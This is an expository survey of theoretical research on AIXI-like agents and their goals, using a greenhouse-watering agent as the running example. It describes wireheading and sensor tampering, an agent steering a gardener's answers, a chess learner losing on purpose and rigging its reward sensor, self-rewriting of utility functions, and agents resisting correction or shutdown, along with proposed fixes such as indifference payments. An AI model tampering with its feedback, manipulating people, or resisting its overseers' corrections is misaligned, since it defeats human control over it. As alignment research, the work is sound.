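An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), stated more compactly that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid the problem, including a smaller class of environments and a utility function that no program can compute, but considers a bounded utility function the simplest. Heinisch's original rule needs no bound, because a fixed lifetime and finitely many percepts leave only finitely many histories to average over. For an agent with an endless life, a bound is probably the right answer, but its drawback is that additional healthy plants must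 eventually count for less and less.

### What is a history worth once it stops?

Even a bounded, continuous *u* must assign a value to histories that end. In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but may end the interaction, so which action is better can depend on that value.

Always taking action 2 is worth only 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, against 1 for always taking action 1, because its reward at step *t* arrives with probability 2<sup>−*t*</sup> and has weight 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. This calculation counts every step after the interaction stops as worth 0. If each of those steps were worth *d* instead, the risky policy would be worth

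$$\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2}{3}\,d,$$

which is more than 1 as soon as *d* is above 1/2. Nothing in the environment determines *d*. It belongs to the utility function, so the designers choose it whether or not they notice.

Ordinary AIXI has *d* = 0 built in, which fits the reading of semimeasure loss as death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) defend this reading on the grounds that a policy takes a history ending in a percept as its input, so an agent can never act again if no percept arrives. They prove that a reward-maximiser values every policy exactly as it would if the missing probability led to a permanent state with a reward of 0.

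Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it does, because the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start. Suppose that one available action means certain death and another has a value other than 0. If no reward is negative, AIμ avoids the deadly action. If every reward is negative, AIμ takes a deadly action immediately. Shifting the reward scale from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

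AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it learns from a biased sample because it never observes its own death. If every step carries a 10% risk of death, each step the agent survives multiplies the true hypothesis's weight by 0.9 relative to an otherwise identical hypothesis with no risk. After 50 steps, the safe hypothesis has gained on the true one by a factor of almost 200. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it takes, tends to 0 even in a risky environment. But the agent may keep believing that an action it never tries, such as jumping off a cliff, is deadly, because its history gives it no reason to revise that belief.

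Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward scale as a safety device. A designer could give an agent negative rewards so that it would destroy itself as soon as it was able to, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is dangerous too and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The proposal also works only if the missing probability corresponds to the destruction of the agent's computer, and there is good reason to doubt that it does.

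### Treating the missing probability as ignorance

In *I "invented" semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth argues against the death reading, which equates the end of percepts with the agent's death. Hypotheses are likely to stop producing percepts after histories with short descriptions. Some of those histories may end with the agent's destruction, but many will have nothing to do with it. AIXI could also expect its computer to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to stop. Since it models itself as outside the world, it might predict a stream of blank observations that its actions no longer affect. An agent with negative rewards might then look for a history after which short programs stop producing percepts, instead of destroying its computer.

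If the missing probability stands for ignorance instead, it belongs to some continuation of the history, but the agent doesn't know which. Its beliefs are therefore a set of probability distributions, containing every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. The Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability, turns such a set into a single value. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

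$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db=\min_{p}\int u\,dp,$$

where ν(*u* ≥ *b*) is the probability that ν guarantees to scores of at least *b*, and the minimum is over all distributions *p* in the set. Wyeth pictures a malevolent character called Murphy who hands out the missing probability so as to make the expected utility as low as possible.

For example, suppose ν gives a probability of 1/4 to sequences that start with 0 and 1/4 to those that start with 1, and the other half of the probability is missing. Let *u* be 0.2 for sequences that start with 0 and 0.8 for those that start with 1. Murphy gives the missing half to the sequences that start with 0, so the Choquet integral is 3/4 · 0.2 + 1/4 · 0.8 = 0.35. The other formula gives the same value, because *u* is certain to be at least 0.2 and the additional 0.6 has a guaranteed probability of 1/4, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 · 1/4 =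 0.35.

In the perilous environment, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst outcome after a stop is a reward of 1 at every later step. That makes *d* equal to 1 and the risky policy worth 4/3, so the agent now prefers the risky action even though it is supposed to assume the worst. If 0 were also on the list of possible rewards, *d* would be 0 and the value would drop back to 2/3, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral always matches AIXI's usual value when rewards are non-negative and 0 is among them.

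The two readings respond differently when the designers shift the reward scale. The table assumes that the rewards listed are the only possible ones.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Death reading: safe policy | Death reading: risky policy | Worst-case reading: safe policy | Worst-case reading: risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −2 | −5/3 |

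Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the agent's choice under the death reading. Under the worst-case reading, the risky policy is ahead by 1/3 in every row because the worst-case value shifts with the reward scale.

The worst-case reading also makes the value easier to compute. A program can approximate from below the probability that a history reaches *h*, but not the probability that it stops there. A hypothesis that seems to have stopped may print another percept after more computation, and the estimate would then have to come down. The Choquet integral needs only the probabilities of reaching each history. Wyeth and Hutter show that if *u* is continuous and lower semicomputable (a program can approximate it from below), then the value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable. This can fail with other scores for stopped histories, for example when some rewards are negative.

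The practical gain is small. A rising lower bound for each of two policies doesn't tell the agent which policy is better. Wyeth and Hutter also note that the known methods for approximating AIXI need only estimates that converge, so the stronger property doesn't directly improve those methods.

It is also unclear whether an ignorant agent should assume the worst, and Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for it. A reader of Wyeth's post replied that an agent can't steer what it knows nothing about, so it should expect worse results there than where it can steer. That supports some pessimism, but not assuming the worst. Another option, Solomonoff normalisation, gives the missing probability to the hypotheses that are still making predictions. Applied to the perilous environment alone, it removes the danger altogether and makes the risky policy worth 2.

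The choice may be avoidable if no probability is missing. Wyeth proved in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (2026) that a program can approximate a mixture of all the computable hypotheses that never stop producing output, with estimates that converge. Wyeth proposes the mixture as an alternative to Solomonoff's prior for predicting sequences. An agent would also need a version that handles actions.

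### What the score leaves out

Putting the utility function inside the agent removes the reward channel, but any real agent must store *u* in memory, and something might rewrite it. Heinisch considers three agents that know this could happen. One plans by its current utility function as if it would always keep it. Another maximises, for each future step, whatever utility function it will have at that step. The third cares only about the function it will have at the end, so it accepts any rewrite that would give it the maximum score, even if it must repeat one default action forever afterwards. The step-by-step agent also accepts such a rewrite if the later gains outweigh what it loses now.

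The agent that plans by its current function can fail in a different way, when that function changes partway through a plan. A commenter on Heinisch's post illustrated this with a two-step game. The agent sends A or B twice, and its present utilities are 10 for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB. Between the steps, someone swaps its scores for AA and AB. If the agent starts with A, aiming for AA, it will then choose B, and its present function rates AB at −1. It would do better to start with B and get BB. Heinisch doubts that an AIXI-like agent would recognize this, because its model of the world doesn't include its own future decisions.

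Even if nobody changes *u*, the agent can satisfy it with false percepts. De Blanc compares a utility function over percepts to a person who cares only about their perception of their family and friends, and calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the proof. Adding actions to the history helps a little. Mennen points out that *u* could then penalise actions that look like tampering, but the penalty would have to be perfect because the agent would exploit any flaw in it. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had a utility function of this type, which scored its observations, and it used the delusion box to fake success. Wyeth, in *AIXI with general utility functions* (2025), does not expect that writing a utility function that is both safe and useful will be easy.

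In the greenhouse, the agent might hold a wet sponge against the moisture sensor. If *u* counts high readings, using the sponge scores as well as watering the plants. The designers could subtract points for the movements that bring the sponge to the sensor, but the agent might instead find a valve that drips only on the sensor. Opening that valve could take the same movements and produce the same readings as opening one that waters the plants. The two histories would be identical, so every *u* would give them the same score. To score the two outcomes differently, the designers would need a utility function over states of the world.

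## Can the agent be given goals about the world beyond its sensors?

The agent's only evidence about the state of the world is its percepts, so a utility function over states has to depend on what the agent infers from them. Hibbard proposed that the agent first learn a model of its environment from its history, then compute utility from the hidden variables in that model. Hibbard calls this a model-based utility function and compares it to caring about dogs that are out of sight. Hibbard can't see or hear the dogs, but infers that they are happy from the belief that they are resting in the kitchen.

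Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the most probable model given the history *h*, and let *z* be a sequence of internal states that the model may have passed through. The utility of the history is then

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

In the greenhouse, a good model has one variable for the soil and another for the moisture sensor. If *u* counts wet soil, pressing a wet sponge against the sensor changes only the second variable and gains the agent nothing. A valve that might drip only on the sensor is a harder case. If the model gives a 70% probability that the valve waters the plants, opening it scores 0.7, and the agent has a reason to look for evidence of which valve it has, such as wilting leaves.

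### Why the agent declines the delusion box

Hibbard tested the idea on Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent replace its own observations. In the first of two examples, the environment consists of three bits. The agent's sensors show two of them, and the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The bits run through a repeating cycle of patterns, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one bit is wrong, which disrupts the cycle.

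An agent that keeps watching always knows the third bit, because that bit copies one of the visible bits with a one-step delay. An agent that turns on the box has to extrapolate the cycle and misses every error. After 100 steps it would guess correctly only about 66% of the time, and eventually half the time. Forged observations can't make up for this, because the score depends on the hidden bit. In the second example, a visible bit keeps its value for four steps before the environment redraws it at random. The agent guesses its next value correctly 87.5% of the time if it watches and 50% if it uses the box.

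The agent declines the box because it needs accurate information to score well. It loses that reason and becomes indifferent to the box if nothing it could observe would change what it does, as when the environment is deterministic and the agent already has a perfect model of it. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a proof for a broad class of agents.

### What the designers must know in advance

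The designers write the utility function before the agent learns its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables by name. They have to describe what they care about and let the agent find a match in the model. In the first example the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". For a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, the description might include his name, his address and some photographs.

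Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can write both the model and the utility function. If they know nothing about it, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world falls in between, since designers know it contains people, buildings and crops, but not how a learned model will represent them. If a description of one of these things matches nothing in the model, the agent fails or keeps exploring until it finds a match. Hibbard assumes some algorithm can do the matching but doesn't specify one.

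Matching is easy in the first example because the visible pattern almost completely determines the agent's model. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 sets of rules of the shortest suitable form. Only one set, which can be written in two equivalent ways, reproduced the pattern. An agent that prefers short models will therefore end up with exactly one variable that its sensors don't show. This isn't guaranteed for a model of a greenhouse, let alone the whole world.

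### Scoring every program

Hibbard's agent relies on its single most probable model, whereas AIXI keeps every program that fits its history. Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* extends the idea to the whole mixture. A program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so Mennen makes utility a function of both:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

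This rule differs from Heinisch's only in that the score is inside the last sum, so two programs with the same percepts can get different scores. If one describes wet plants and the other a wet sensor, *u* can be 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Mennen concludes that there is no danger of wireheading, provided that calculating *u* involves working out what happens in each program and how desirable it is.

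The change is smaller than it looks. Take all the programs that fit a history and average their scores:

$$\bar u(h)=\frac{\sum_q u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

An agent that maximises this average by Heinisch's rule takes the same actions as Mennen's agent. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point about rewards that the agent can't see. So a utility function over histories could in principle produce the behaviour the designers want, but they could write that function down only by going through the programs. Mennen's version lets them state the goal for each program separately, but it requires a *u* that can find the plants in every program.

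### A theorem and its premise

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, turned Hibbard's argument into a short theorem. The agent takes one action *a*, which leads to a state of the world. The state has two parts, an inner state *x* and a delusion function *d*, which describes what has happened to the agent's sensor. Suppose that the utility function ignores *d*. The value of an action is then

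$$V_u(a)=\sum_{x,d}B(x,d\mid a)\,u(x)=\sum_x B(x\mid a)\,u(x),$$

where *B* gives the agent's beliefs about what the action leads to. The proof only has to add up the probabilities of all the delusions that can accompany each inner state. Two actions with the same effect on the inner state have the same value, whatever they do to the sensor, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. There is also an approximate version. If tampering can change *u* by at most ε, ignoring the tampering changes the value of an action by at most ε.

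The theorem shows only that the agent is indifferent to tampering, since the agent acts once and has no later use for its sensor. In Hibbard's examples, the agent needs its sensor later, so it has a reason to keep the sensor working.

Most of the theorem's force comes from the premise that *u* ignores *d*, and a utility function over states need not do that. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is a utility function that applies the delusion to the inner reward, *u*(*s*) = *d*(*u*′(*s*)). Its value is highest when the delusion turns every reward into the maximum. This counts as a function of the world's state because the sensor is part of the world. The greenhouse has an equivalent:

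| State of the greenhouse | *u* counts wet soil | *u* counts high readings |
|---|---|---|
| Soil wet, sensor untouched | 1 | 1 |
| Soil dry, sensor untouched | 0 | 0 |
| Soil wet, sponge on sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Soil dry, sponge on sensor | 0 | 1 |

Suppose watering succeeds 80% of the time, while using the sponge always produces a high reading but leaves the soil dry. Watering is worth 0.8 whether *u* counts wet soil or high readings. The sponge is worth 0 if *u* counts wet soil and 1 if it counts high readings. To apply the theorem, the designers must be able to tell which part of the state is soil and which part is sensor.

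### Programs have no common vocabulary

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, shows how hard this is even for a precise goal. The agent is meant to make diamond, and its score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But AIXI's hypotheses are programs for a Turing machine, so computing the score requires finding the atoms in such a program. Soares calls this task ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of objects and properties that a model uses to describe the world.

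Only a program's output has a fixed meaning, because AIXI compares it with the percepts that arrive. One program might store a list of atoms, another might store the values of quantum fields, and a third might do the same calculation with its memory encrypted. *Ontology identification*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes a more extreme case, in which the program simulates a large universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and predicts AIXI's percepts. To count the diamonds around AIXI, the utility function would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had already counted the diamonds.

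One response is to allow only hypotheses that use a known vocabulary. The article imagines AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms. Each atom has a type, so the utility function can measure diamond by counting carbon atoms (type 6) bound to four other carbon atoms. But our universe follows quantum mechanics. The simplest atomic hypothesis that fits quantum experiments describes an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic would therefore try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe that contains this computer, and it is unclear what it would do in ours.

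A less restrictive option is to require causal models, such as networks that specify which variables influence which. The designers could then define diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds, a definition that has no clear meaning when the model is an arbitrary program. But the simplest network that fits the data might itself simulate some other program, and the designers would again have trouble finding the diamonds inside it. The definition is also too broad, because pictures of diamonds have other causes, including the camera and perhaps an earlier photograph.

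### Translating a goal into a new model

Designers could write the goal for a model they understand and have the agent translate it whenever it finds a better model, instead of fixing the goal's vocabulary forever. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a method for this translation. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's models have finitely many hidden states, and each action determines the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

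The method looks for a map φ from the new model's states to probabilities over the old model's states, and for a second map in the other direction. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other, so that translating a state, predicting the result of an action in the other model and translating back gives nearly the same answer as predicting it directly. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. De Blanc's program searches for the maps with the smallest total error. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by the probabilities that φ gives them.

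In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best maps from ten runs match each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. The goal carries over as hoped, with a utility of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.

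The right outcome would be less clear if the goal had been to stand in the third position from the left. De Blanc's map now gives the third of the five positions a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth a utility of 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. The map in effect treats "third from the left" as "second from the right". Both descriptions meant the same position in the old corridor, so the designers had no reason to choose between them.

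De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is computationally intractable for large models. It also works only if the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

### Two programs that no evidence can separate

Suppose that the greenhouse plants are behind a wall, and that the agent can open a valve and read a moisture sensor but has no other way to check on them. Program W describes a valve that waters the plants and the sensor. Program S describes a valve that drips only on the sensor. The two programs predict exactly the same percepts for every sequence of actions. If S is 10 bits longer than W, the odds at the start are

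$$\frac{w_W}{w_S}=\frac{2^{-\ell(W)}}{2^{-(\ell(W)+10)}}=2^{10}=1024.$$

No percept can change these odds, so they are still 1,024 to 1 after a million cycles.

The agent can also pour water over the wall by hand, which reaches nine plants out of ten under either program. If utility is the share of plants that get water and these two programs have all the weight, the valve has an expected utility of 1024/1025, or about 0.999, and pouring has 0.9, so the agent uses the valve. With a different universal machine, S might be 10 bits shorter than W instead. The valve's expected utility would then be about 0.001, and the agent would pour by hand for the rest of its life. An arbitrary choice of machine can therefore permanently determine what the agent does when its goal concerns something beyond its sensors. An agent that maximises reward doesn't have this problem, because W and S predict the same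 rewards.

Perfect ties should be rarer than this example suggests, because in most greenhouses the agent could send a camera over the wall or ask the gardener, and the two programs would predict different results. The problem is most serious for things the agent can never check, such as what happens after someone switches it off.

De Blanc's method does not break the tie the way the designers want. Suppose each program has just two states, valve closed and valve open. The programs then have the same structure, and the method deliberately ignores labels, so it matches the open state in S with the open state in W. If the designers wrote their goal for W, the method gives the full score to a wet sensor with dry plants.

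In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when a translation is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable quantities but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must account for all the dependence between the two quantities. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if either quantity alone is enough to determine her variable's value. For example, the temperature of a gas can be worked out from any large portion of the gas, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion carry no information about those of another.

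The condition is necessary because Bob may use either quantity as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable must be a function of each. If the condition holds only approximately, so does the theorem. In a greenhouse with sensors in two separate beds, "the water main is on" could meet the condition, but "the plants behind the wall are wet" cannot, because no sensor reveals whether they are. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it inside a program.

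*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* instead rules out goals that depend on undetectable differences. It compares them to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no observable effect. The reward may still depend on things the agent doesn't currently see, as long as some experiment would reveal them. The post proves that for every such reward function, there is an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. The experiment can be destructive. In one example, the agent shapes metal inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to check the result ruins it.

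This removes the need to find objects inside programs, because the reward depends only on how the world would respond to the agent. It also requires W and S to get the same score, so the agent can't prefer wet plants to a wet sensor unless it has some way to tell them apart. The post also gives the example of a bodyguard robot that might have to block a bullet with its own body. If death always looks the same to the robot, its death must get the same reward whether or not the person it was protecting survives.

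### Learning the mapping from examples

If designers can't describe wet soil in the vocabulary of every program, they might teach the agent what they mean with labelled examples. But if nobody interferes with the sensor in any of the examples, "wet soil" and "high readings" give every example the same label. The agent then can't tell from the examples which one the designers mean, just as it can't tell W from S by its percepts.

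The designers therefore need examples in which the sensor's reading doesn't match the soil's moisture, such as dry soil with a sponge on the sensor, labelled 0. The label also has to reach the agent by a route that the sponge doesn't affect. Everitt and Hutter point out that a utility function like the one in their counterexample fits the observed reward whether or not the agent has tampered with that reward, so rewards that arrive through a corrupted channel can never be evidence against the function. Even a correctly labelled example doesn't rule out "high readings, except when there is a sponge", which is like the camera hypothesis with an added exception. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might start with too little weight to cause trouble, but they don't prove it.

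The agent could also ask its programmers about unclear cases. The Alignment Forum article notes that the agent would then have to locate "programmer" in its model too, and could lose track of the programmers just as it loses track of the diamonds. Some of the questions would be about what to count as diamond rather than about facts. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people may disagree about even when they know all the relevant facts about chimpanzee brains.

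Hibbard later gave up on writing human goals down in advance. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that people can't adequately describe their values with any set of rules, so an AI should learn them statistically. An agent that learns from people can ask about carbon-14 when the question comes up, but it receives their answers as percepts and may be able to influence what they say.

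## Can the agent learn its goal from people and let them correct it?

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts out uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from experience. The designers give the agent a list of candidate utility functions and a rule *P*(*u* | *h*) for how probable each candidate *u* is after a history *h*. The agent then takes the action

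$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

Here *h*<sub>&lt;k</sub> is the history so far, and *h* ranges over the complete histories that could follow. The inner sum averages the score of a complete history over the candidates.

The average uses the probabilities that the candidates would have at the end of *h*, not their current ones. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's rule, explains why with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. Suppose both places are equally likely, delivering to the right one scores 1, and checking where the person is subtracts 0.1 from the score. If the drone scored the future by its present beliefs, going to either place would have an expected score of 0.5 whatever it found out. Checking first would lower that to 0.4, so the drone would never check.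 Under Dewey's rule, checking first has an expected score of 0.9, because by the end of *h* the drone will know which utility function is right.

The inner sum depends only on *h*, so it is a utility function over histories, like the one in Heinisch's rule. Defining it indirectly, through a learning rule, may be far easier for the designers than writing it out in full, but the agent will exploit a flaw in the learning rule as readily as a flaw in a utility function.

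### Steering the evidence

Suppose the greenhouse agent thinks the gardener is equally likely to want orchids or moss. If the gardener wants the plant the agent grows, the expected score is 0.3 for orchids, which are difficult, and 0.9 for moss. The wrong plant scores 0. If the agent asks and the gardener answers honestly, the expected score is 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.6. But if the learning rule treats any answer the gardener gives as true, and the agent can talk the gardener into answering "moss", the agent expects 0.9. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a design by imagining a magic button that rewrites people's brains. The design has a problem if pressing the button would raise the agent's expected utility.

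Everitt and Hutter found the same problem in agents that learn from reward. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function of the person who gives it. The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* predicts which state *s* an action leads to and which reward *r* then arrives. *C* gives the probability of each candidate utility function, and updates it as if the reward always equalled the true utility of the state. The value of an action is

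$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

Their example is a chess program with two candidate utility functions. The first, with probability 2/3, assigns −1 to losing, and the second, with probability 1/3, assigns +1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position.

| Action | Value |
|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position, leave the reward sensor alone | 0 |
| Lose, leave the reward sensor alone | −1/3 |
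| Lose, fix the reward sensor at 1 | 1 |

Only one candidate goal gives a lost game a score of 1, so a reward of 1 after a loss makes the program certain that it was supposed to lose. It therefore loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to report a reward of 1.

The chess example generalises. After a reward *r* in state *s*, only candidates with *u*(*s*) = *r* remain, so the average score of *s* is *r*. The value of an action is therefore its expected reward. Without a further restriction, this value learner behaves exactly like an agent that maximises reward.

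### A constraint on actions

Everitt and Hutter's restriction compares the agent's two sets of beliefs. The agent may take an action only if, for every reward *r* and every state *s* that the action could lead to,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

The reward the agent expects to receive must match the reward it thinks the state deserves. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test because *B* assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while *C* assigns it only 1/3, the probability that losing really is good.

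The theorem that removes the incentive to tamper takes two steps. The constraint lets us replace *B*(*r* | *s*) with *C*(*r* | *s*) in the value of an action. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)=C(u),$$

so the value becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The formula no longer includes reward. The agent now scores the state of the world by its current beliefs about what people want, and it can't raise that score by producing convenient evidence. The chess program gets 0 for the neutral position and −1/3 for losing, so it doesn't lose on purpose.

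The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change the estimated chance that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. They took this requirement from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which examines when an agent that learns its values has a motive to choose them.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

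- *B* and *C* agree in every state where nobody has tampered with the sensor.
- The agent always has at least one permitted action.
- The sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with it.
- The agent acts once and receives one reward.

The candidates must also score the world and not the sensor, as in the theorem about utility functions that ignore the delusion.

The hardest assumption to meet is that *B* and *C* agree, but meeting it is easier for the designers than listing all the ways to tamper. They need only a few states in which they are sure the sensor is honest. In those states *B* is also right about the true utility, so they can work out *C* by solving linear equations. Everitt and Hutter tried this in a toy world with 20 states, seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions, where two well-chosen honest states were enough. A reward-maximiser in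 the same world always went to a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constraint left the value learner only honest states to choose from.

In a realistic agent, *B* and *C* would never agree exactly. A strict test might forbid every action, while a loose one might allow some tampering. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much *B* and *C* can disagree before the result fails, and whether it holds for an agent that acts more than once.

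### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Designers could also make an agent learn by overwriting its stored utility function whenever they know of a better one. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent would try to avoid learning. A companion paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), explains why. It lets every action include a choice of the agent's next policy or utility function, and compares three ways of valuing the future.

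The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then, while the ignorant agent plans as if it will never change. These resemble two agents that Heinisch described. A realistic agent scores the future by its current utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will have by then.

Suppose the greenhouse agent's utility is 1 in every cycle in which the plants get water, and γ is 0.95. With this utility function, the agent manages to water the plants in 60% of cycles. It could replace the function with one that is always 1, but would then water them only by chance, in 10% of cycles.

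| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 12 | 20 |
| Ignorant | 12 | 12 |
| Realistic | 12 | 2.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal by its own standard, because a utility of 1 at every step gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself and might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues add that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI is one of them because its action rule assumes that the same rule will choose all its later actions.

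The realistic agent keeps its goal, in that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. The proof is by induction. If a new policy would act worse than the old one after some percept, its expected value is strictly lower, because every percept has a positive probability, so the agent doesn't choose it. Hibbard had proved a weaker version for an agent that rewrites itself only if it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also holds when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

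It covers only the histories that the agent's own actions lead to, and it assumes the agent knows how each action would change it. It also doesn't stop the agent from faking its percepts, for example by hacking a chess board to report a win.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call the general rule "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function). The agent predicts future states and scores them with its current reward function. An agent that gets updates to this function from its manufacturer then gains nothing by forging one that always gives the maximum reward, because its current function would give the resulting states a low score.

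### Why an agent that keeps its goal resists correction

The same reasoning applies to updates that the manufacturer really wants. Suppose the manufacturer wrote a utility function that counts high readings of the moisture sensor, and the agent scores 1 in every cycle by holding a wet sponge against the sensor. With γ = 0.95, it expects a discounted total of 20. The manufacturer wants to replace the function with one that counts wet soil. The corrected agent would water the plants, which succeeds 80% of the time, so that future is worth 16 under the old function. A realistic agent will accept any loss smaller than 4 to prevent the correction.

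Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2016 paper. They add that if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The agent may also remove a tendency to explore that its designers added, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. It may even protect an arbitrary planning horizon. In *Value learners & wireheading*, an agent that looks *N* steps ahead wants its next self to look only *N* − 1 steps ahead, so that both care about the same stretch of time.

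Dewey's agent avoids part of this problem because its utility function never changes. It changes only its beliefs about the candidate utility functions, and by its own standard it gains from improving them. But it protects its list of candidates and its learning rule as firmly as any other agent protects a goal, so if the right utility function isn't on the list, the designers face the original problem again.

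Researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist when authorised people try to correct it or switch it off. An agent that doesn't foresee what a correction will do doesn't resist it. Researchers have proposed ways to make an agent similarly indifferent to corrections, and only to corrections, when it otherwise foresees the consequences of its actions.

### Paying the agent for its loss

Stuart Armstrong's method is to compensate the agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, consider an agent that switches from a reward function *R* to another, *R*′, after a history *h*. At the switch it receives one extra payment,

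$$C=V(R,h)-V(R',h),$$

where *V*(*R*, *h*) is the most it could have expected from then on under the old function, and *V*(*R*′, *h*) is what it now expects under the new one. In the greenhouse, the corrected agent scores 1 whenever it waters the soil successfully, so it expects 16. It loses 20 and gains 16, so the payment is 4. Its total is 20 with or without the correction, so it has no reason to resist. If the new function were easier to satisfy than the old one, the payment would be negative, and the agent would have no reason to provoke a correction either. In AIXI's case, an observation such as a signal from the gardener triggers the switch, and the agent calculates both values with its usual mixture over programs.

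Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for *R* before the switch and for *R*′ afterwards. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later works at the bar, where it earns a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 if a random check of 1% of guests finds a mistake. Half the guests are adults, and guests look their age two times out of three. Judging guests by their looks earns an average of about 0.50 per guest, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99. With the compensating reward, future drink sales no longer influence the robot at the door, so it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

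Under this method, an agent that deleted the payment rule would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so it has no reason to keep the rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than *V*(*R*′, *h*), which gives the agent a small reason to keep it. But if the agent can influence when it is corrected, this also gives it a small reason to provoke a correction.

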